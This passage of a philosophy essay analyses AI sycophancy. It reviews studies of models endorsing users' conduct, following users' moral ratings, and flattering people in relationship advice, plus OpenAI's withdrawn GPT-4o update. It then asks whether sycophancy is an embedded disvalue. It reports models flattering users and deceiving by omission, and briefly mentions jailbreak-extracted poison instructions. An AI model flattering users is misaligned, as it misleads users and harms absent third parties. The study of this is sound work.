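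Neither account gives a rate of sycophancy before or after the update. The second calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change may have contributed. The episode is good evidence that altering the mix of rewards can change a product's behaviour within days of release, but it doesn't show how much the thumbs-up data contributed.

### How often models endorse what users do

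Cheng and colleagues measured social sycophancy in 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Llama. They counted only the answers that explicitly took a side on the user's action, and calculated the share that endorsed it.

On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the average model did so about 87% of the time. The paper describes the models' rate as 48% higher, which must mean percentage points rather than a relative increase, because The Decoder reports from the paper's chart that individual models were between 38 and 55 percentage points above the human figure.

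The 87% figure excludes answers that took no side. For the median model, that left 885 answers to the 3,027 requests, fewer than a third. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports that the findings also hold when the count includes implicit endorsement.

The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the forum had blamed the poster, so the human endorsement rate was zero by construction. The models cleared the poster in 51% of cases on average. On 6,560 statements about problematic actions, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a document, they endorsed the action 47% of the time.

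These rates are for people asking about their own conduct, often when they have behaved badly. We can infer little from them about sycophancy when models draft letters or look up facts, and a usage-weighted rate would have to combine them with rates for all other uses. Some of the models are also old, such as those from the Llama 3 family, so the results may overstate sycophancy in current products.

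In July 2026, *Science* published an exchange about how the models compared with people. In the letter *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng accepted that the models endorsed users much more than people did, but questioned the method. Simanaitis, in *CONSEQUENCES OF A.I. SYCOPHANCY*, quotes Meng's objection that highly rated comments and expert answers may not reflect ordinary social life, in which people flatter each other too.

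In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use a chatbot as an adviser, an editor or an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. They had compared the models with outsiders who had no stake in the dispute, because users often regard chatbots as neutral. Their findings also held when they compared the models with paid online workers. They left open whether close friends would have agreed with the user more or less than strangers did.

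Strangers are a sensible comparison for a product that people treat as an impartial judge. But if users would otherwise have asked a loyal friend, the difference could be much smaller than 48 points.

### What sycophantic answers do to users

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined a dispute in which online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong, and read either an endorsing or a disapproving answer. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns.

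Participants who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or repair the relationship, by about half a point. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 1.5 to 2 points for feeling in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to repair the relationship. In messages written to the other person, 75% of participants in the non-sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic condition.

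Making the answer warmer or more neutral in style did not significantly affect these judgements, which supports treating courtesy and sycophancy separately. It also didn't matter whether participants thought the answer came from a person or a machine. But people who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected.

The design can't show how much of the difference is due to flattery, because the comparison group received disapproval. Endorsement may have made people more confident, or criticism may have made them less so. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition and found that people often read neutral answers as endorsement. In the live conversations, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. The study measured intentions immediately afterwards, not what people later did.

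Participants rated sycophantic answers 9–15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return for similar advice. Developers who use such ratings in preference training will therefore tend to reward the answers that made people less willing to apologise.

One small study, *Feeling Right vs. Being Right* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), does include a neutral condition. Its 31 participants discussed three moral dilemmas with an AI system that agreed with them, merely avoided challenging them, or was neutral. Sycophantic answers increased people's confidence in their decisions but reduced open-minded thinking. Neutral answers were uncomfortable at first but led to more flexible thought.

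Ryu and colleagues' participants felt supported by sycophantic answers but found the conversations unproductive, whereas Cheng and colleagues' participants rated such answers more highly. Flattery may please people less when they have also experienced a neutral adviser. But with only 31 participants, this is a suggestion to test on a larger group.

### Moral ratings that follow the user's

In *The Moral Cost of Agreement*, Zhou, Littlejohn and colleagues (2026) tested three sizes of a more recent model, GPT-5.4. They used an AI model to generate 25 morally ambiguous scenarios, five in each of five areas such as fairness and loyalty, then screened them and revised some. In one, a financial analyst uses unapproved software because he thinks it reduces errors. Each size of the model rated the action in each scenario from −5 (not acceptable) to +5 (acceptable), first without the user's opinion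 and then after the user had given a rating of −5, −2, +2 or +5. The researchers ran each scenario 33 times per size under each of these five conditions, which produced 12,375 ratings.

The researchers calculated how much closer the model's average rating moved to the user's. On fairness, for example, the largest model's average went from −3.43 to −4.65 when the user said −5, a movement of 1.22 points. The table gives the number of areas, out of five, in which the movement was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests:

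| User's rating | Largest model | Mini | Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| −2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| +2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| +5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So the models followed users who condemned an action far more than users who strongly approved of it. The published table seems to give the largest model's results for +5 the wrong sign. The model's average rating for care and harm questions rose from −2.35 to −2.03, towards +5, but the table records this as movement away. Correcting the sign would change little, because the rating moved only about a third of a point.

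These results can be reconciled with those of Cheng and colleagues, who found that models readily approved of bad behaviour. The users in that study were mostly asking about themselves, while the users here were judging a stranger. A model could be sycophantic in both cases, excusing the user in the first and condemning whomever the user condemns in the second.

Some of the movement may not be moral agreement. The models had to give a number, and the prompt already contained one. When the user said −2, Mini's averages fell between −1.88 and −2.21 in all five areas, which looks a lot like copying. But copying can't explain why +5 had no effect. Zhou and colleagues rightly call the statistics exploratory, since each area had only five scenarios.

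### Rates in real conversations

The best evidence about ordinary use comes from a developer's own records. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In about 6% of these, some 38,000 conversations, people asked for guidance about what they should do. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations.

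The rate varied widely by subject. It was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, so they contributed about 3 percentage points of the overall 9% rate, or a third of the sycophancy found. The rate across the other guidance conversations was about 7%.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which people pushed back and 9% of those in which they didn't. People pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Arguing with an adviser about one's partner is ordinary, so sycophancy in these conversations isn't a product of unusual pressure.

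If 6% of Claude conversations asked for guidance and 9% of those were sycophantic, sycophantic guidance made up about 0.5% of all conversations. The overall rate of sycophancy must be at least slightly higher, because the study didn't look for praise of weak essays or faulty code. There is no comparable figure for how often models praise weak work in ordinary use.

The 9% is far below the 87% calculated from Cheng and colleagues' figures, but the two percentages measure different things. Cheng and colleagues counted every explicit endorsement, including warranted ones, and left out answers that took no side. Anthropic counted only answers that its grader considered sycophantic, as a share of all guidance conversations. It also studied only its own newer Claude models and used another Claude model as the grader, and staff checked only a small subset by hand.

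### Attempts to reduce sycophancy

Anthropic used these findings in training. It identified how people pushed back, such as by criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and wrote artificial conversations about relationships that included this pushback. Claude produced two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles.

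To test the result, Anthropic took real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic and asked new models to continue them as if the earlier answers were their own. This was a difficult test because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and sycophancy also fell across guidance conversations as a whole. The reduction may not be the same in ordinary use. Anthropic says it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data, because many other things changed between the two models.

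In its published assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic also reports that sycophancy had "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6. It qualifies this by mentioning "wet blanket" responses, presumably ones that discourage users too much. A developer can make a model less sycophantic by making it more negative, but a model that finds fault with everything is no more useful to someone with a good business plan than a sycophantic one.

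Shapira and colleagues propose a more exact remedy, which subtracts a penalty from the reward for agreement. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy while keeping the model as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce. In the example of the weak poem, subtracting 0.5 from the reward for praise would keep the rate at 20%. The same penalty would be harmful if the poem were good, so developers still need a way to tell when agreement is unwarranted.

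Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest improving the data instead, by recruiting more representative judges and checking that the examples don't reward agreement with users who are wrong. Their grader also records the opposite error, in which a model strongly challenges a valid claim. Developers who measured both errors could see whether a new model had become more accurate or just disagreed more often.

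## Whether sycophancy counts as an embedded value

People who agree on how often a model flatters its users could still disagree about whether it embodies a disvalue. The main accounts of embodied values are easiest to compare on a single case, such as the Claude models that Anthropic studied in March and April 2026. By Anthropic's count, these models were sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people asked for guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships.

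Brey, van de Poel, Klenk and Heyndels didn't discuss sycophancy when they set out their accounts, so every verdict on it here extends what they published. The closest published verdict is van de Poel's claim that the recommender system fails to embody certain positive values.

### Which value sycophancy harms

Sycophancy is a behaviour, not a value. Spyware, for example, sends data to strangers, but the disvalue it embodies is harm to privacy. We need to identify which value a model harms when it flatters someone.

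Truth is one candidate for the value that sycophancy damages. But we defined sycophancy as agreement that sacrifices accuracy or sound advice, so it damages one or the other by definition. Researchers can, however, discover how often a model does this in ordinary use.

Honesty is a different value from accuracy, because an adviser can mislead without saying anything false. It is less clear that a language model can be dishonest, since it may have no opinion to conceal. We can avoid that problem by calling a model honest if its verdicts don't change to suit what the user hopes to hear.

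Sycophancy can also harm autonomy. Brey reports Friedman and Nissenbaum's argument that software agents can undermine users' autonomy by not giving them relevant information. If someone asks a chatbot whether to move out of the family home, and it leaves out an obvious objection because she sounds determined, she still makes her own decision, but without something she would have wanted to consider.

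A sycophantic answer may please the user, and user satisfaction is a value too. Since an artefact can have conflicting tendencies, a model may promote satisfaction and harm honesty in the same conversation. The user's satisfaction may explain why she comes back, but it doesn't remove the harm to honesty.

### Whether the tendency spans the central uses

On Brey's account, the answer depends on whether sycophancy appears across the model's central uses. Only about 6% of the conversations in Anthropic's study were requests for guidance. Software development accounts for far more of what people do on Claude.ai, but there is no comparable figure for how often the models praise faulty code. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether the models embody harm to honesty in general, because the unmeasured uses make up most of the total.

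The case for counting sycophancy as an embedded value is stronger if we judge chatbots only as advisers on relationships, where they flatter users in 25% of conversations. Flattery at that rate makes every such conversation unreliable, because someone who asks about her marriage can't tell whether to trust the answer. A bathroom scale that showed the weight its owner hoped for on one morning in four would be unreliable every morning for the same reason. A built-in consequence is supposed to be what normally happens, and the unreliability meets that condition even if 25% looks too low for the flattery itself to do so.

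That seems enough to say that these models embodied harm to honesty when giving relationship advice, if Anthropic's automated grader was roughly right. Much of the sycophancy also seems to have been avoidable, since Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor in a difficult test of relationship advice.

Brey doesn't require anyone to have intended sycophancy for it to count as an embedded value, and all three origins of bias he borrows from Friedman and Nissenbaum seem to apply. Judges who slightly prefer agreeable answers bring a preexisting bias. Preference training can amplify it, which is a technical effect. Emergent bias arises as people bring more personal decisions to a general-purpose assistant, because a fault that did little harm in one context does more in another.

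### What the developers say they intend

Van de Poel's account requires evidence about intentions. OpenAI publishes the behaviour it wants in its Model Spec, first released in May 2024. When the company revised the document in February 2025, it wanted its model to be a "firm sounding board" rather than a source of praise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*. OpenAI's Joanne Jang said at the time that users shouldn't have to engineer their prompts to stop the model from merely agreeing with them (techyes, *OpenAI is rethinking how AI models handle controversial topics*). *SpecEval* (2025), which compares models' behaviour with their developers' published guidelines, treats the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 as a breach of the Model Spec.

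OpenAI has since revised the document several times. According to its *Model Release Notes*, in October 2025 the company added examples in which the model acknowledges a distressed user's feelings without reinforcing ungrounded beliefs. On 18 August 2026, it clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. Neither change suggests that OpenAI now favours flattery.

Anthropic evidently did not intend Claude to flatter users, since it trained Claude to be less sycophantic about relationships and judged the answers against its written principles, which it calls a constitution.

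Such evidence concerns aims rather than results. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a target and doesn't claim that the company's models already meet it. Publishing the target partly answers Klenk's complaint that outsiders can't discover what designers intended. But a company also shows its priorities in what it rewards during training, and outsiders rarely see that.

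### Failing to embody honesty

If the developers didn't intend the flattery, then on van de Poel's account the models embody no disvalue. They fail to embody honesty, at least as advisers on relationships, because their designers aimed at honesty and the models don't reliably achieve it.

A sycophantic chatbot is more like the badly designed pacemaker than the recommender system, because its developers, like the pacemaker's, were trying to promote the value it fails to embody. The recommender system's designers weren't trying to promote truth, so it is odd to criticise the system for failing to embody truth. "Fails to embody honesty" is an informative criticism of a chatbot whose developers have said they want it to be honest.

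A developer might reply that the model does embody honesty when people use it properly, which includes asking for criticism. OpenAI would find this hard to argue after Jang's remark, because if users shouldn't need special prompts to avoid mere agreement, asking a plain question is already proper use.

The verdict could change if a company kept using a training signal, such as thumbs-up clicks, that it knew rewarded agreement. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" (quoted in techyes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong*). A company that knew this would foresee some flattery without necessarily intending it, as a dentist foresees pain without intending it.

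We can tell the two apart by asking whether the company would think its plan had failed if the clicks no longer produced flattery. If it uses the clicks to find confusing or unhelpful answers, it would be glad to lose the flattery. If it uses the clicks because flattered users come back, flattery is its means of keeping those users. It then intends the flattery, regardless of its published guidelines, and van de Poel would have grounds for saying that the model embodies a disvalue.

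OpenAI's actions in 2025 suggest that it didn't intend the flattery. It withdrew the update within days and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This may help, but long-term satisfaction isn't the same as honesty, since people can be content for years with an adviser who never contradicts them.

### What easy validation lets people do

Klenk would ask what the model enables normal users to do, and whether there is reason to welcome or oppose it. A sycophantic chatbot gives users approval at any hour, and they often regard it as neutral. A nervous speaker who wants courage before a talk may benefit from that approval. But it also helps someone who wants an excuse for reading his partner's messages dismiss a reasonable doubt, and his partner has reason to oppose that.

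Klenk's three questions have mixed answers when applied to people seeking approval from Claude. Almost anyone can try to get it under normal circumstances, but success is far from certain, since Claude usually wasn't sycophantic even when people pushed back.

Klenk's definition is harder to apply when a person wants a candid opinion and gets flattery, because it fits unrequested effects badly. A defender could answer that a chatbot appears to offer independent opinions, which makes it easy to rely too heavily on its advice. But we can't tell how much trust the advice deserves without knowing how often the chatbot flatters people in ordinary use, so Klenk's account then needs the same evidence as Brey's.

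### A harmful function that nobody intended

The harmful unintended functions that Heyndels discusses all contribute to social inequality. Extending his account to sycophancy requires another larger system to which flattering answers contribute. A quarrel between two people might qualify. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants who received sycophantic answers were less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. If this reluctance lasts beyond the conversation, flattering answers help prolong quarrels, an effect nobody intended.

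This notion of a function excludes very little, but Heyndels also requires that somebody intended the harm or culpably failed to notice it. OpenAI's oversight looks culpable. None of its tests before the April update tracked sycophancy specifically, even though researchers had described sycophancy in detail by 2023 and OpenAI had publicly said in February 2025 that it didn't want a flattering model.

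A stricter version would require that flattery help explain why the model exists in its present form. OpenAI released the April update partly because users had responded well to it in trials. If they responded well because it flattered them, flattery contributed to its release. But OpenAI withdrew the update within days because of the flattery, so flattery had this function only briefly, if at all. It could have the function more permanently at any company that chooses between model versions using ratings that flattery improves.

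### Harmful answers obtained only under pressure

On Brey's account, flattery in everyday use differs from poison-making instructions that only a skilled attacker can extract from the model. The instructions may be far more dangerous, but extracting them is a peripheral use of the model.

Van de Poel can also distinguish an attacker who extracts poison instructions from a user who gets flattery in answer to a plain question. The user is following the use plan, but the attacker departs from it, so his success doesn't show that the model fails to embody safety when people use it properly. By Klenk's questions, the poison instructions count for only a little, since few people can obtain them and the circumstances are unusual.

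Heyndels's account has more difficulty distinguishing flattery from describing poisons when tricked, because both behaviours can contribute to harm in some larger system. The stricter version of his account distinguishes them better, because flattery may help explain why a company keeps a particular model, but nobody keeps a model because attackers can trick it into describing poisons.

Flattery that appears after a user has objected twice and a poison recipe that appears after two hundred attempts by an expert both follow pressure from the user. Only the flattery is part of typical use, since people ordinarily argue with an adviser about someone they love.

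### Whether users want to be flattered

Flattery may be a disvalue even if users prefer it, because people may like one flattering answer but dislike an adviser who gives nothing else. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic answers more highly, and OpenAI saw a similar pattern in its feedback. But Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the April 2025 version "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to techyes.

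A high rating also doesn't show that someone wanted flattery. When a man is pleased to hear that his business plan is excellent, it is usually because he thinks the plan has passed some test. If he learnt that the chatbot would have praised any plan, most of his pleasure would disappear. He wanted a good plan, and he rated the answer highly because he believed he had one.

Brey calls a practice "morally opaque" when people generally don't understand that it raises an ethical question. His example is using search engines, which everybody knows about, though few people realise that the ranking methods contain biases. A chatbot's flattery is often opaque in this way, because it works best on people who don't recognise it.

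The objection is stronger when users know what they are choosing. Brey describes a project to improve informed consent in a web browser. Its designers wanted users to understand the benefits and risks, choose voluntarily and receive the information in clear language. A chatbot could meet similar conditions by offering a setting called "encouragement only" and explaining what the user gives up. A runner who chose that setting for the week before a marathon would have little reason to complain that the chatbot only encouraged them.

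However, a user's consent doesn't cover everyone a system affects. Value-sensitive design, a design method, distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a system, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it. When a user talks to a system about their marriage, the absent spouse is an indirect stakeholder who hasn't agreed to anything but may have to live with the result.

### Whether sycophancy is only a defect

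In a blog post on OpenAI's first explanation of the GPT-4o update, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the model's sycophancy a "bug in ChatGPT's personality". One could conclude that sycophancy is a fault to repair, not a value that the model embodies.

Calling something a defect assumes a standard that it fails to meet. A chatbot that agrees with everybody would be working perfectly if that were its purpose. It is defective because it is supposed to give honest answers, so anyone who calls flattery a bug has already judged the model by a value.

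It also matters whether a defect is in a single unit or in the design. If one car in ten thousand leaves the factory with a loose brake cable, the fault is in that car, but if the design makes the cables work loose in every car, the design is unsafe. The GPT-4o update was like the faulty design, because everyone who used it used the same model. On Brey's account, a fault of this kind can be an embedded disvalue for as long as it lasts, even if the company wants to repair it.

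The word "defect" does convey that the designers were trying to do better, which "embedded disvalue" leaves out. Their intention is relevant to blame, which explains why van de Poel's verdict appeals to developers, but it matters less to someone who has just taken bad advice.

### Whether it belongs to the settings or to one version

People usually use a language model through a product that adds standing instructions, a memory of earlier conversations and settings the user can change. In January 2026, OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, but users could still choose another basic style and adjust characteristics such as warmth and emoji use. If changing a setting removes flattery, it may seem wrong to attribute that flattery to the model.

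We can attribute sycophancy to the product as people ordinarily use it. Like the product, most of Brey's examples are assemblies of parts, and a car's pollution belongs to the car even though an engineer could trace it to the engine. The default settings matter most because they determine what happens to everyone who doesn't change them. If a hospital builds the same model into its own service with different instructions, the resulting artefact may lack this disvalue or have a worse one.

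Testers can find out how much the settings contribute to the flattery by changing the instructions. If the flattery disappears, the developer can repair the product without retraining the model. If it persists under many different instructions, the model itself has the tendency. OpenAI evidently didn't think new instructions were enough in April 2025, because it went on to restore the earlier model.

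Frequent updates raise a similar difficulty. Between January and May 2026, OpenAI announced at least five changes affecting the tone or style of ChatGPT's fast "Instant" models. When it retired GPT-5.1 in March, existing conversations with that model continued automatically on newer ones, so a user could start a conversation about her marriage with one model and finish it with another.

So a verdict applies to a single version and may not stay relevant for long, but that is no reason to doubt it. One version of GPT-4o was sycophantic even though it lasted only a few days. If successive versions have the same tendency, it becomes reasonable to attribute it to the product line or to the training method they share.

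The verdict on a single version of a model can also change if its uses change. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left it available to outside developers who build models into their own software. If those developers use it mainly to sort invoices, its central uses have changed, and its tendency to flatter people about their marriages no longer affects many of those uses.

### Whether "embedding" is the wrong picture

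Johnson and Verdicchio object that talk of embedding treats values as fixed things that someone inserts into an artefact. They prefer the idea of co-production, from the social study of technology, which holds that technology and society continually shape each other. People's interpretations of values change over time, including in response to new technologies.

Johnson and Verdicchio discuss an advertising system on a social network that Lambrecht and Tucker studied. The system showed an advertisement for scientific and technical jobs to fewer women than men, although the wording was deliberately gender-neutral. Advertisers compete to reach young women, so showing them an advertisement costs more, and the system was designed to keep costs down. Johnson and Verdicchio argue that the gender bias resulted from the code together with the auction, the advertisers' aims and social ideas about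 gender, and wasn't in the code itself.

Another example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter to learn from the people it talked to. Some users set out to teach it abuse, and Microsoft shut it down in less than a day. Johnson and Verdicchio argue that Tay was racist only as a system that included those users. They add that Tay was a new kind of thing to which the word "racism" applied.

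Much of this applies to sycophancy. A model's flattery depends on judges who prefer agreement, companies that collect clicks and users who ask a chatbot about their marriages. The word's meaning has changed too, since a sycophant used to be a person who hoped to gain something. Johnson and Verdicchio are right to warn that people who look only at the code will think better code is the whole solution. A company may do as much good by recruiting different judges or by no longer measuring success by how often people return.

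Sycophancy depends partly on the model itself. When Anthropic compared Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6, both received the same user messages, so the difference in sycophancy came from the models. Brey has this kind of difference in mind when he attributes a tendency to an artefact.

Johnson and Verdicchio support their argument with the example of Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts missiles. They ask whether, if its designers embedded the value of defending Israeli lives and Hamas then found a tactic that gets past it, the value would have been removed, and by whom. These questions are easier to answer if a value is a tendency that holds in ordinary contexts than if it is something inside the machine. The new tactic would change the context and weaken the tendency without anyone altering the machine.

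### How an adaptive agent can lose a value

Van de Poel treats AI systems as partly made up of artificial agents, programs that act without constant supervision, interact with their surroundings and adapt to them. Such an agent can "disembody" a value by adapting so that it no longer promotes the value in normal circumstances. It can lose a value this way while working exactly as its learning method requires, unlike a dike that becomes unsafe by crumbling.

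A chatbot can adapt during a conversation, although its parameters normally stay fixed. It may start with a candid opinion and back down when the user objects. By van de Poel's definition, the model loses the value of honesty only if backing down becomes the norm. One such conversation isn't enough, because the model may be just as candid with the next person.

A model can also change when its developers retrain it on what users liked. If new rewards helped to make GPT-4o more sycophantic, as OpenAI believed, the model lost some of its honesty without anyone intending it. This differs slightly from the case van de Poel describes, in which the system changes itself, because people retrained the model. But the designers still didn't choose the new behaviour, which resulted from the feedback they chose.

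Van de Poel recommends monitoring such systems, redesigning them when necessary and perhaps making some of their rules impossible to alter. OpenAI did something like this in June 2025 with another model, o4-mini. Its automated monitoring detected more content flags after an update, and OpenAI withdrew the update within a week. Such monitoring will miss flattery unless it is designed to detect it.

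### Embodying a value, representing one and having one

If a chatbot embodies harm to honesty, it may sound as though the chatbot has bad values. The philosopher James Moor's classification of machines helps to show why this doesn't follow. He distinguishes four types:

- Ethical impact agents affect people in morally important ways, whether or not anyone designed them to.
- Implicit ethical agents behave in accordance with a value because their designers programmed them to do so. A cash machine that reports balances correctly is an example.
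- Explicit ethical agents represent moral categories and use them to work out what to do.
- Full ethical agents also have features such as consciousness, free will and intentions, as people do.

Van de Poel holds that implicit agents embody values and that mere impact agents don't, because nobody designed their impact. Whether explicit agents do depends on how they acquire their values. If designers build in a moral theory, the agent typically embodies some values from the start. If it learns from its surroundings, it initially embodies none and may pick up disvalues. Chatbots seem to combine the two, since developers train them partly on written principles and partly on people's preferences.

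In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, Torben Swoboda and Lode Lauwaert deny that the cash machine embodies honesty, because it only follows instructions and has no representation of honesty. They think of a value as something that ranks options. An honest person in a bookshop, for example, ranks putting an expensive book back on the shelf above stealing it. In their view, an AI system can embody honesty if it contains a model that produces such a ranking and reliably guides its choices.

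Their evidence comes from tests that Pan and colleagues ran on 134 text-based adventure games. In one test, they gave a program that had learnt to win the games an "artificial conscience", a language model that scored the immorality of each possible action and made the program less likely to choose high-scoring ones. The program then behaved better in ten of thirteen moral categories but worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. In another test, a GPT-4 agent received instructions to be a good person, including not to lie. It behaved better in every category except deception, where it was slightly worse.

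These results show that a representation of moral values can change what a system does, but may not change a behaviour it is meant to change. The exception here was deception, which is close to sycophancy because the tests counted white lies and lies of omission. Swoboda and Lauwaert suggest that the material used to train the artificial conscience didn't clearly label such lies as wrong. That can't explain the GPT-4 agent's behaviour, because that agent had an explicit instruction.

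So an artefact can represent a value without embodying it in Brey's sense. A chatbot may write a sensible essay on the dangers of flattery and then flatter a user who asks about a business plan. Representation isn't necessary for embodiment either. A bathroom scale that showed its owner the weight she hoped for would harm honesty each time she used it, even though it represents only numbers.

Having a value is different from embodying one. Van de Poel says that it would be a category mistake to describe people as embodying values. People have values, which they can endorse, neglect or feel ashamed of betraying. Whether an AI system could have values in this way depends on whether it could be something like a full ethical agent, and Swoboda and Lauwaert don't claim that any could. A user who learns that a chatbot praised her terrible business plan may say that it was trying to please her.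 Even if it wasn't, she could be right that it tends to praise terrible plans.
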